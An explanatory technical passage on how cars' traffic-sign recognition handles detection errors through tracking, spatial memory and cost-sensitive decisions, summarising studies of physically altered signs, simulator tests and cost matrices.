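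Locking on the first confident reading, without a vote, gave an accuracy of 62.64%, lower than with no memory at all, because the lock also preserved brief errors. Adding the full method to a competing recogniser lowered its accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%, partly because the tracker dropped 7.4% of that recogniser's detections and a separate rule for small advertisements discarded others.

A stable label can still be wrong. Mishra and colleagues point out that a system which gives the same wrong label in every frame scores 100% on their measure of consistency. When they tested the system on unusual versions of known signs and on types of sign missing from its training data, its accuracy was 37.05%. The main fault was misreading unknown signs with high confidence, and the locking rule checks for high confidence.

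Collecting several readings also takes time. During a road trial, the system read signs about five times a second, so at 71 km/h the car travelled about 4 metres between readings and 20 metres while collecting five. Most signs stayed in view long enough, but some, such as those on exit ramps, could disappear before the software had locked a label. Lazar and colleagues saw a related effect in their much larger set of recordings. Their pipeline missed 0.32% of signs in towns, 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on highways. It also missed fewer signs in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%). The team attributes both patterns partly to speed, since a slower car takes more pictures of each sign.

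### Memory that lasts until the car passes

A tracker normally drops an object after at most about three seconds without a detection. That is too short when a car is queuing behind a lorry that hides a stop sign, because the car must still stop at the sign however long it waits. Spatial memorization solves this by storing the sign with its position and clearing it only when the car has passed it.

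In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues reported that this design is common in production cars. To test for the memory, they parked a car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past where the sign had been and watched the display.

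Three of the four models kept the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds. The fourth, which recognises stop signs but not speed limits, had lost it after 20 seconds. The other three all recognise speed limits, and storing a limit is useful because it does not apply until the car reaches the sign. Each of the three showed a new limit only when the car was about halfway past the sign.

### Why memory treats missed and false signs differently

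Let *n* be the number of independent moments at which the car could detect and store a sign. A moment here means an interval long enough for the software to store something, which may take many frames. If the car misses a real sign with probability *m* at each moment, it misses the sign altogether only if it fails every time. For independent events the probabilities multiply, so:

P(sign missed altogether) = *m*ⁿ

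Now suppose that a billboard looks like a stop sign to the software with probability *f* at each moment. The car avoids storing a false sign only if it gets the billboard right every time, which has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Therefore:

P(false sign stored) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the detector has a 90% chance of missing the real sign at each moment (*m* = 0.9), it misses the sign at all ten moments with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the car still catches the sign in about 65% of approaches. If the detector has a 5% chance of mistaking the billboard for a stop sign at each moment (*f* = 0.05), the car stores a false stop sign with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

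Correlation between frames weakens both effects. If ten moments fall into two groups of five, and all the readings in a group are right or wrong together, the car has only two independent readings. The table shows how the results change with the number of independent moments.

| Independent moments | Real sign missed altogether (*m* = 0.9) | False sign stored (*f* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
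| 5 | 59% | 23% |
| 2 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% |

Correlation thus makes missed signs more likely and false signs less likely, as long as the error rate at each moment stays the same. If the frames are so correlated that they amount to one independent moment, memory has no effect on either error.

The asymmetry also depends on the rule that the car stores a sign after a single detection. A developer can instead require two or three. The next table applies these rules to ten independent moments. The detector misses the clear sign 20% of the time, and the faint and false signs have the same error rates as before.

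| Detections required | Clear sign lost | Faint sign lost | False sign stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 35% | 40% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 74% | 9% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 93% | 1% |

Requiring three detections almost eliminates this false sign and hardly affects clear signs, but it makes the software more likely to miss signs that are distant, dirty or briefly visible. Developers still use the single-detection rule for some properties. For example, when Lazar and colleagues' software detects in one frame that a sign is part of a larger panel, it applies that finding to the whole track.

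*Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes an early speed-limit recognition system that missed about 10% of signs but reported less than one false sign in 150 minutes. At about 20 frames per second, that is less than one in 180,000 frames. False detections have to be this rare because a car passes far more objects than signs. The mapping simulation described earlier lists poles, billboards and parts of buildings as typical causes. It draws the number of false signs at random, but on a real road a misleading billboard stays in place, so every passing car has several more chances to store it as a sign.

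### When the car reads one sign as another

When the software mistakes one sign for another, it makes both errors. For example, if it reads a stop sign as a speed limit, it misses the stop sign and reports a false limit. What remains in memory depends on whether a later reading overwrites an earlier one.

Suppose the software misreads a 60 sign as 120 in 30% of readings at long range and in 2% close up. The memory ends up with 120 in 30% of approaches if it keeps the first reading, and in 2% if it keeps the latest. Keeping the latest reading is usually better for speed limits because a nearby sign covers more pixels. But a single late error, caused for instance by motion blur as the car passes the sign, can then replace a long series of correct readings. Neither rule helps if snow covers the first digit throughout the approach.

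Overwriting is less straightforward when the two signs require different actions. A stop sign and a speed limit can both apply at the same place, so the software may store both. If one detection is enough to store a sign, and the software misreads the stop sign as a speed limit 10% of the time, then over ten independent readings it will almost certainly store the stop sign but also has a 65% chance of storing the false limit. Wang and colleagues expect a driver in this situation to see the correct and incorrect signs alternately or together. They did not test signs misread as other signs, and they leave open which overwriting rule production cars use.

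### Altered signs and production cars

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether altered signs that mislead researchers' networks also mislead cars sold to the public. They reproduced three published alterations, called RP2, SIB and FTE, that are meant to make a sign undetectable. They made two versions of each, using a different publicly available network for each one, and applied them to a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

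Two of the four car models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were five functions to test. The team tried six alterations on each function and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. They counted an alteration as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

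The cars recognized unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the other two, both involving a stop sign and the same car model, hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the alterations on networks they had not been designed for. The two successes were surprising because the original papers reported success rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for those methods. The team could not determine why one production car was easier to mislead than the researchers' own networks.

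Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason for the low overall rate. Earlier papers usually averaged an alteration's success over all the frames in an approach. To allow for memory, the team divided an approach of length *d* into *k* equal stretches and measured the success rate in each, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ. A car travelling at speed *v* that needs time *t* to store a sign has *d*/(*vt*) opportunities to do so. The revised success rate for hiding a sign, which they call SysHA, is:

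SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)^(*d*/(*kvt*))

The corresponding rate for making a false sign appear is SysAA:

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₖ)]^(*d*/(*kvt*))

When the success rate is the same in every stretch, these formulas reduce to those on the previous pages, with *n* = *d*/(*vt*). Given two opportunities, an alteration that works half the time has a 25% chance of hiding a sign and a 75% chance of producing a false one. With five opportunities, the chances are 3% and 97%.

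The team then recalculated the results of the three hiding methods on stop signs. They used the networks each method was designed to mislead and averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times of up to a second.

| Method | Average success per frame | Revised success (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE's results show why the average was misleading. The method hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, where a car with memory would have stored the sign. On six networks that the alterations were not designed for, the average for the three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

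The revised measures also reversed which attack worked better, hiding a sign or creating a false one. Measured per frame, SIB was about three times as good at hiding a stop sign as at creating a false one on the network it was designed for. With memory included, it hid the sign in 45.1% of cases and created a false one in 87.6%. On unfamiliar networks, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%. Another published refinement had raised the per-frame success of false signs by 22%, but it raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded at least once in nearly every case.

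The tests on the cars only partly support memory as the explanation for why alterations fail. The one model that did not keep signs in memory resisted all six alterations, while both successes occurred on a model that did keep them. Something other than memory must have protected the first model, perhaps a network quite different from those used to design the alterations. The results also fit poorly with the formulas' assumption of independence. If each run depended on a series of separate chances, some combinations of car and altered sign should have succeeded in one or two of the three runs. None did, which suggests that the outcome depended mainly on how a particular car's software responded to a particular sign.

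But three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An alteration that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The team could not add more runs, because testing one car already took over two hours. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the daylight would have changed during that time.

The conditions also favoured the cars, because the researchers drove at 5 mph on an empty car park roof on sunny afternoons. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car had one independent chance each second to store the sign, and each chance failed 90% of the time, it would miss the sign on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and about two-thirds of approaches at 30 mph. The 6.67% figure may therefore be too low for ordinary driving, and the study has no results for rain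 or darkness.

The number of cars the results apply to is also unclear. The paper lists five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and says that four of them were tested. Under the researchers' agreement with the manufacturers, it does not say which four or link any result to a brand. The researchers estimate that their findings cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts all sales of the five brands, including the untested one, and assumes that each model represents its whole brand.

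The team tested production cars only with hidden signs, not fake ones, so it remains unknown how many detections these cars require before they store a fake sign. In UC Irvine's announcement, Wang said that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to create a fake stop sign. The evidence for this comes from the formula and from tests on researchers' networks.

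## When does a wrong belief about a sign change what the car does?

Some errors persist through tracking and memory and leave the software with a false record, such as a limit of 120 where the sign says 60, or no stop sign at a junction that has one. A false record changes how the car drives only if the planner uses the affected value, the error lasts long enough, it covers the stretch of road where the car has to respond, and no later stage or person overrides it.

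### Whether the planner uses the value

In simplified form, a planner drives at the lowest of several speeds:

target speed = min(speed limit, safe speed for the bend, speed that keeps a safe gap, speed the driver has set)

A misread limit changes the target speed only if it changes the lowest value. If the software reads a 60 sign as 120 while the car follows a lorry at 55 km/h, the car stays at 55 until the lorry turns off, then speeds up. That may happen several kilometres after the sign, when the cause is hard to trace. If the software reads a 120 sign as 60 on an empty motorway, the car slows at once. In traffic, errors that lower the limit are therefore more likely to affect the car than errors that raise it.

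Some planners ignore the camera's reading altogether, such as Autoware's module for stop signs, which relies on the map.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers by Qingzhao Zhang, Shaocheng Luo and colleagues, similarly distinguishes obstacle errors from sign errors. A false obstacle ahead forces a car to stop, and failing to detect a real one nearby can cause a crash. Sign errors affect the car's plan less directly and cause harm only in particular situations. The survey adds that researchers usually demonstrate sign errors with stop signs, where the consequence is easy to see, and have explored other signs less.

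### How long the error has to last

How long an error must last depends on two settings in the tracker, the number of consecutive detections that start a track and the number of consecutive misses that end it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), a simulation study by Ningfei Wang, Yunpeng Luo and colleagues, compares three pairs of settings. The times below assume 20 frames per second.

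| Source of the settings | Detections to start a track | Misses to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Apollo | 4 (0.2 s) | 6 (0.3 s) |
| Autoware | 3 (0.15 s) | 5 (0.25 s) |
| A research tracker | 4 (0.2 s) | 40 (2 s) |

The software drops a sign it already tracks only if the detector misses that sign for the entire time in the last column. Three of the four production cars described earlier kept signs for at least a minute. Keeping signs for a long time also prolongs the effect of a false sign.

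Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a test system with the third pair of settings and a planner that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared. Suppose this car is travelling at 30 mph and its detector detects a false stop sign 25 metres ahead in only four frames. The planner brakes until the track ends two seconds later, and the car slows to about 15 mph. With Apollo's settings, it would slow only to about 28 mph.

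A wrong label can also make the software drop an object it was tracking correctly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that Apollo and Autoware are less likely to match a detection to an existing track if their types differ. In an experiment on recorded driving data, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and its movement history, then started a new track for a motorcycle. The team tested vehicles rather than signs, but a sign tracker with the same rule could lose a stop sign if the sign were misread as something else for long enough.

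### The stretch of road where the car has to respond

To stop at a line, a car needs a distance of

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before it brakes and *a* is its deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, the second term is about 15 metres. A delay of half a second adds about 7 metres. Gentler braking lengthens the distance considerably.

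| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) | Added by a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 6 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 7 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 8 m |

The software must register the stop sign while the car still has room to stop. The useful stretch of road runs from where the detector can first read the sign to the last point from which the car can still stop. A missed detection before that stretch makes no difference, because the sign is still too small to read. Within the stretch, one correct reading can make up for many misses if the tracker needs only one.

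If the software first registers the sign after the last braking point, the car can slow down but cannot stop before the line. Suppose a branch hides the sign until the car is 12 metres away. Even if the detector works perfectly from then on, a car braking hard from 30 mph will still break the rule, crossing the line at about 13 mph if it reacts instantly and at about 24 mph if it takes half a second to react.

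Errors after the last braking point usually do no harm if the car has already begun to slow, but this depends on the planner. The planner that Shen and colleagues used speeds the car up again if the tracker drops the sign while the car is below its normal speed, so a long enough gap in detection could cancel a stop that had begun correctly.

Speed limit signs work differently, because the limit applies from the sign onwards. The camera can correct a misreading only until the car passes the sign. After that, the car keeps the wrong limit until another sign, a map entry or the driver replaces it, so a misreading that lasts a second or two can affect several minutes of driving.

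### The System Error Propagation Graph

Zhang, Luo and colleagues combine these conditions in a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes represent physical causes of error, errors in a component, and consequences on the road. Arrows called transitions connect the nodes, and each can have a condition that must hold before the error can spread. Several errors may have to occur together to cause the next one.

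Each node also has attributes, such as "continuity", which is low if the error affects one frame, medium if it affects several frames but not reliably, and high if it affects every frame. Other attributes describe how precisely an attacker controls the error, how large it is and how close its effect is to the car. A set of rules defines how these attributes change from one stage to the next. The following rules are the most relevant to signs.

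| Stage | Rule | Example with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An attack that works in under 90% of frames has at most medium continuity | The detector misses an altered stop sign in 70% of frames, so continuity is medium |
| Tracking | Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high | A flickering false sign becomes a steady one |
| Sensor fusion | The error must dominate the combined result | Another source that reports the sign can block the error |
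| Planning | Some errors change the plan only in certain scenes | A hidden stop sign matters only if the car's route passes it |
| Actuation | Braking or a collision requires an error close to a moving car | A false object far ahead does not cause hard braking |

In the team's account, a physical change to a sign causes the camera software to miss it almost continuously. The error reaches the planner only if the sign matters in that scene and no map data supplies the missing sign. In that case, the planner sets no stopping point and the car crosses the stop line. This breaks a traffic rule, but a collision would also require another road user in the junction.

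If the detector misses a stop sign that is on the map, the error stops at the planner. The error stops earlier, at the tracker, if the detector still sees the sign occasionally, because the tracker tolerates the misses in between. For the same reason, according to the survey, attacks that hide objects must work with few interruptions.

Combining sensors is a common way to block errors, but researchers have rarely tested how well it works against attacks. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that the survey reviewed, only 4 had been tested on a system that combined sensors. For signs, a car is more likely to check its camera against a map than against another sensor.

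The graph gives no probabilities, so it can show that an error could reach the road but not how often it would. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. In a later survey, 15 security researchers each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. The categories come from research on attacks, so they are less suited to ordinary faults such as a branch in front of a sign.

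### Closed-loop tests with hidden stop signs

To measure how often a missed sign leads to a violation, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. If the car brakes, for example, the sign grows more slowly in the image and the detector has more chances to find it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues ran such a test on published alterations that hide stop signs, including RP2, SIB and FTE, which were also used in the later tests on production cars. They printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine stretches and measured how often four common detectors found the sign in each.

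The researchers then used a driving simulator, which generated detections of the stop sign from its known position. They randomly deleted detections at the rates they had measured on the road. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo, and controllers for speed and steering. The simulated car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, starting from a slightly different position each time.

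In the researchers' tests, no altered sign made the car cross the stop line, although detection failures averaged as much as 71.2%. The tracker had always recorded the sign before the car reached its last braking point. For example, SIB hid the sign from one detector in 53.1% of cases on average, but in only 9.6% at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph had to brake.

The average of 71.2% includes distances at which the detector could not find even an unaltered sign, so altering the sign had less effect than the figure suggests. The next table compares failures for altered and unaltered signs. The averages for unaltered signs are calculated from the paper's detection rates, weighting the nine stretches equally. The same method reproduces the paper's averages for altered signs.

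| Detector and alteration | Unaltered sign missed, average | Altered sign missed, average | Altered sign missed at 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 65.4% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 9.6% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 12.7% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

In the first row, the alteration raised the average by only about 5 percentage points. YOLOv2 never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The result of no violations also seems meaningful for this detector only at 25 mph, because a later table in the paper, which includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for unaltered signs, has no result for YOLOv2 at 30 or 35 mph.

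In an earlier study, *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. They tested three alterations (RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter) on a simulated city street. They combined speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather. They also compared three versions of the software. One estimated the distance to the stop sign from its size in the image, another took the distance from a map, and the third combined the camera's detections with the sign's entry in the map.

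RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the line. ShapeShifter succeeded only at 10 mph and only with two of the three software versions, where the car drove through without stopping in every run. From 15 mph upwards, the car stopped in every run, although ShapeShifter hid the sign in at least 99% of frames within 10 metres.

Only the slowest car failed, because the tracker dropped the sign before braking began. The tracker dropped a sign after two seconds without a detection, and in that time a car covers 9 metres at 10 mph but 27 metres at 30 mph. The slow car needed only 3 metres to stop, so before braking it spent more than two seconds near the sign, where the alteration worked best. At 30 mph, the planner started to brake 26 metres from the line, when the software was still tracking the sign.

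At 10 mph, the car stopped even though RP2 and SIB also hid the sign for 50 frames in a row, more than the 40 misses that end a track. This is harder to explain, but some of those frames may have come after the car had stopped or when it had almost reached the line.

### How much the tests prove

These results support the view that tests of a detector alone exaggerate the danger of altered stop signs. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the attack and defence evaluations they surveyed measured the effect on a vehicle's driving, and only 7.4% of those on detecting objects with cameras did. They cite an estimate that an attack on a detector could succeed in up to 98% of frames without affecting tracking.

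But the absence of violations applies only to the alterations and software that the researchers tested. Wang, Luo and colleagues got different results when they changed the braking and tracking settings. At 35 mph with hard braking, FTE still caused no violations. When they limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it requires the car to register the sign about 36 metres away, and the detector never found the altered sign beyond 35 metres.

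When the team redesigned the attacks around the whole driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average.

The simulated car tolerated some types of missed object better than others. In the same study, a published clothing pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average, without being redesigned. This shows that a tracker and planner cannot be relied on to compensate for detection errors in general, though it does not mean that people are always harder to detect than signs.

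Ten runs at each speed are also too few to rule out occasional violations. The two studies share several researchers and used the same simulator, so they are not fully independent.

Shen and colleagues checked how closely the simulator matched a real road. They drove past a ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph and compared the detector's confidence scores with those from a simulated approach. The average correlation was 0.75, and the lowest was 0.62. This is good agreement for one alteration at one speed, but the comparison did not test how realistic the simulated tracker, planner or brakes were. Wang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real self-driving systems is unclear and leave tests on commercial vehicles to future work. The later tests on production cars partly filled this gap, though they checked only what the cars displayed.

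Past claims of safety are also a reason for caution. Shen and colleagues note that a 2017 paper declared there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for self-driving cars. Within a year, two other papers demonstrated successful physical attacks on such detectors.

Both simulation studies tested only one sign error, a missed stop sign, so they don't show what happens when software reads a 60 sign as 120 or stores a stop sign that doesn't exist. The studies also tested deliberate alterations, which worked well at some distances and poorly at others, but a sign that has fallen over or is hidden behind a tree can be unreadable for the car's whole approach.

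### Simulating perception errors

Driving simulators often give the planner perfect information about the road, or create artificial camera images that may not cause the same errors as real ones. A perception error model avoids both problems. It takes the true state of the simulated world and adds errors with the statistics that engineers have measured in a real detector. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write this as:

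PEM(*W*) = *W* + *ε*

Here *W* is the true world and *ε* is the error. The simulator doesn't have to draw realistic pictures or run the neural network, so engineers can test many more situations. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that used such models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking would fail, and that argued photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the important features of the errors.

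Wang, Luo and colleagues used a simple perception error model that has one failure rate for each stretch of road and treats every frame as independent. For example, one detector missed the sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Those misses could be scattered, or the detector could have missed the sign for the entire stretch on about one approach in ten. The simulation assumes scattered misses, which do less harm.

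Yan and colleagues use a model that can represent runs of errors. It switches randomly between states, such as "detected" and "missed", and the switching rates determine how long each state tends to last. This is a Markov chain, in which the chance of switching depends only on the current state. If the model leaves the "missed" state at a rate of *μ* per second, the average gap in detection lasts 1/*μ* seconds, and the chance that a gap lasts longer than *T* seconds is:

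P(gap longer than *T*) = exp(−*μT*)

Suppose two detectors each miss a sign 10% of the time, but the gaps in detection average 0.1 seconds for the first and 2 seconds for the second. If the tracker drops a sign after 2 seconds without a detection, about 37% of the second detector's gaps are long enough to end a track, compared with about two in a billion for the first.

The Markov chain assumes that a gap is equally likely to end in the next moment no matter how long it has lasted. This may suit random flicker, but a sign behind a parked lorry becomes visible when the car reaches the right position, and one covered in snow may never become visible. To represent these cases, engineers would have to make the switching rates depend on the scene, which requires much more data.

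Yan and colleagues model missed objects and random errors in measurements, such as the distance to the car ahead, but not confused labels. A model of sign recognition would also need how often the software mistakes each sign for each of the others, how long the confusion lasts and whether a later reading corrects it. Engineers could measure common confusions on recorded drives, but rare ones might not appear in the recordings, in which case the simulator would never produce them.

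Errors can also depend on what the car does. A car that slows down takes more pictures of a sign, with less motion blur, while a car that moves closer to a lorry may have its view of the sign blocked. If engineers measure error rates on recorded drives and then simulate errors at those fixed rates, the errors won't change when the simulated car changes speed, although they would for a real car.

Simulations cannot cover every situation, so Yan and colleagues also tried to prove mathematically that a car will behave acceptably despite perception errors. They derived a condition under which the average squared deviation from the desired motion stays below a fixed bound, even with random gaps and noisy measurements, and applied it to adaptive cruise control. This kind of bound suits following another car, because the system can correct a small deviation a moment later. It is less useful at a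 stop line, because a car can have a small average deviation over many approaches and still fail to stop on one of them.

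## Which confusions are dangerous, and how can the danger be calculated?

A classifier's accuracy is the share of signs it labels correctly, so every wrong label lowers it by the same amount. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* contrasts two mistakes that networks often make. Reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 can make a car speed up on a street full of pedestrians. Mistaking a school-crossing sign for a cycle-crossing sign matters much less, because both warn of vulnerable people ahead.

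The researchers scored each possible confusion 0 if it was harmless, 1 if it was minor and 10 if it might cause a serious accident. They tested three networks on 6,315 images, half of the German benchmark's test set. The table shows the minor and serious errors they reported. The other error counts follow from the networks' accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy | All errors | Harmless | Minor | Serious |
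|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 368 | 168 | 155 | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 166 | 84 | 62 | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 118 | 74 | 27 | 17 |

EfficientNetB0 made 29% fewer errors than VGG16 but only 15% fewer serious ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would overestimate how much safer it was.

### Cost matrices and expected cost

A cost matrix lists the cost of every combination of true sign and reported sign. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats reporting a sign as acting as though that sign were really there, so each entry is the cost of an action in a given situation. If *P*(*s*) is the probability that the true sign is *s*, and *C*(*a*, *s*) is the cost of action *a* when it is, then:

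expected cost of *a* = sum over all signs *s* of *P*(*s*) × *C*(*a*, *s*)

The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a car has to choose between stopping and driving on, with these invented costs:

| Action | There is a stop sign | There is no stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 5 |

The model gives "stop sign" a probability of 10%. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and stopping has an expected cost of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The car should therefore stop, even though there is probably no stop sign. Elkan's own example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although it is most likely legitimate.

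To find the lowest probability at which stopping is worthwhile, call the probability of a stop sign *p* and compare the two expected costs. Stopping is cheaper when

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/105 ≈ 4.8%

Software that discards every label scoring below 0.5 would not pass this stop sign to the planner. The calculation also requires a calibrated model, since a reported 10% may otherwise mean a true chance of 1% or 40%.

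The threshold depends only on how bad a missed stop sign is relative to a needless stop. When the probability is just above 4.8%, a car that stops makes about 20 needless stops for every real stop sign it would otherwise have run. Whether that is acceptable depends entirely on whether a missed sign is 20 times as bad as a needless stop.

Elkan warns that people often measure the entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. He criticises a well-known set of bank data in which refusing a loan costs 1 if the customer would have repaid it and 0 otherwise, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The stop-sign table may contain a similar mistake. Stopping takes time whether or not there is a sign, so perhaps both entries for "stop" should be 5. This would barely change the threshold, which would become 5/100, or 5%. But if the entry for missing a sign were only 10, the same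 correction would raise the threshold from 33% to 50%.

A real car also has intermediate options, such as easing off the accelerator. Suppose this has a cost of 1 and gives the camera a clear view of the sign while there is still room to stop. Its expected cost is then 1, compared with 4.5 for stopping at once.

### Risk that changes as the car approaches

In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) developed a method for deciding when a car's view of a sign is good enough to act on. They simulated the car's approach using 10 kinds of sign from the German benchmark, with images that were coarse and noisy at first and became sharper as the car got closer.

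The method divides the car's approach to the sign into six intervals. In each interval, the network classifies several images, and the software uses the spread of the network's outputs to estimate how likely each sign is to receive the highest score. The software then uses a cost matrix to calculate the possible losses from choosing each label.

The method rates a label by its worst cases, using a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk. With the setting Liu and colleagues chose, this is the average cost in the worst 10% of cases. Suppose label A has a 40% chance of costing €5,000, and label B has a 2% chance of costing €100,000. Both have an expected cost of €2,000. But in the worst 10% of cases, A costs €5,000 on average and B costs €20,000, because B costs €100,000 in a fifth of those cases and nothing in the rest.

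The software combines the risks from all the intervals so far, giving more weight to recent ones. If *R*ₖ is a label's risk in interval *k*, its accumulated risk after *K* intervals is

(1 − *μ*)/(1 − *μ*ᴷ) × (*μ*ᴷ⁻¹*R*₁ + *μ*ᴷ⁻²*R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ), with the last term taken at *k* = *K*

where *μ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *μ* is 0.5, each interval counts half as much as the one after it. The car acts once the label with the lowest accumulated risk falls below a limit, which the team set at €10,000. This limit would allow label A but not label B. A higher limit lets the car decide earlier, with more time to brake, but accepts larger potential losses.

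When the images were poor, the software usually chose the construction sign, because the action for that sign was to go slowly and carefully. For one sign for which an error would be serious, it waited until the last interval. Choosing the label with the lowest risk instead of the most probable label improved the share of correct actions by nearly 20%. The team measured this improvement within single intervals, without accumulating the risk.

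This result doesn't show how much the method reduced the total severity of errors, because the share of correct actions counts every wrong action equally. Accuracy has the same weakness, which the method is meant to correct.

The simulated noise also varied independently from pixel to pixel, but snow on a sign can cause the same confident misreading in every image. The outputs would then hardly vary, and the method would assign a low risk to the wrong label.

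### Who sets the costs, and from what data?

Liu and colleagues let the user set the cost matrix. For their own tests, they combined cost estimates for traffic-sign violations, including fines and vehicle damage, drawing on a 2010 study of how violations affect the cost of accidents with victims. This gives the matrix some basis in real accidents, but accident records include only violations that ended in an accident, and most misread signs don't cause one. To estimate the cost of a misreading, a developer would have to multiply the cost of an accident by the chance that the misreading causes one, and the method has no separate term for that chance. Fines are an even weaker guide because they reflect what the law punishes rather than how badly people are hurt.

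In the N-version study, the researchers assigned the severity levels themselves. The table shows part of their matrix, with the levels converted to scores.

| True sign | Reported as limit 60 | Reported as limit 120 | Reported as stop | Reported as danger | Reported as go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 60 | – | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit 120 | 10 | – | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
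| Danger | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Several entries are hard to defend. Reading a stop sign as "go right" scores 0, although a car that turns right without stopping could hit someone crossing the junction. Reading 60 as 120 scores the same as reading 120 as 60, although the two mistakes pose quite different dangers.

A test that Elkan describes reveals a deeper problem. If one label never has a higher cost than another, whatever the true sign is, software that minimises cost never needs the other label. Among these five signs, "danger" never has a higher cost than "stop", and it has a lower cost if the true sign is a speed limit. Although the judgements in the matrix are plausible, a car that chose its labels by it would never have a reason to report a stop sign, even if it were certain of seeing one. This did not happen in the researchers' tests, because they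 used the matrix only to compare networks and decide how much weight to give each one.

Papers also differ on how dangerous false detections are. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) grades confusions between pedestrians, vehicles and background from one plus sign to four. It gives four to reading a pedestrian as background, but only one to reading background as a pedestrian. The N-version study, by contrast, gives its highest score to reading a speed limit as a stop sign. Liu and colleagues also consider it more dangerous to read a 30 mph limit as a stop sign than as a 15 mph limit. Cars react differently to objects and signs, so the papers do not directly contradict each other, but a developer could justify very different thresholds depending on which approach they followed.

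### How speed affects stopping distance and injury

Physics and accident data can replace some of these judgements, especially for speed limits. A car's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so a car at 70 km/h has 12.25 times as much energy as the same car at 20 km/h. If both cars react in half a second and brake at 6 metres per second squared, the slower one stops in about 5 metres and the faster one in about 41. If a child runs into the road 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops about 5 metres short of the child. The faster car covers nearly the whole 10 metres before its brakes take effect, so it hits the child at almost 70 km/h.

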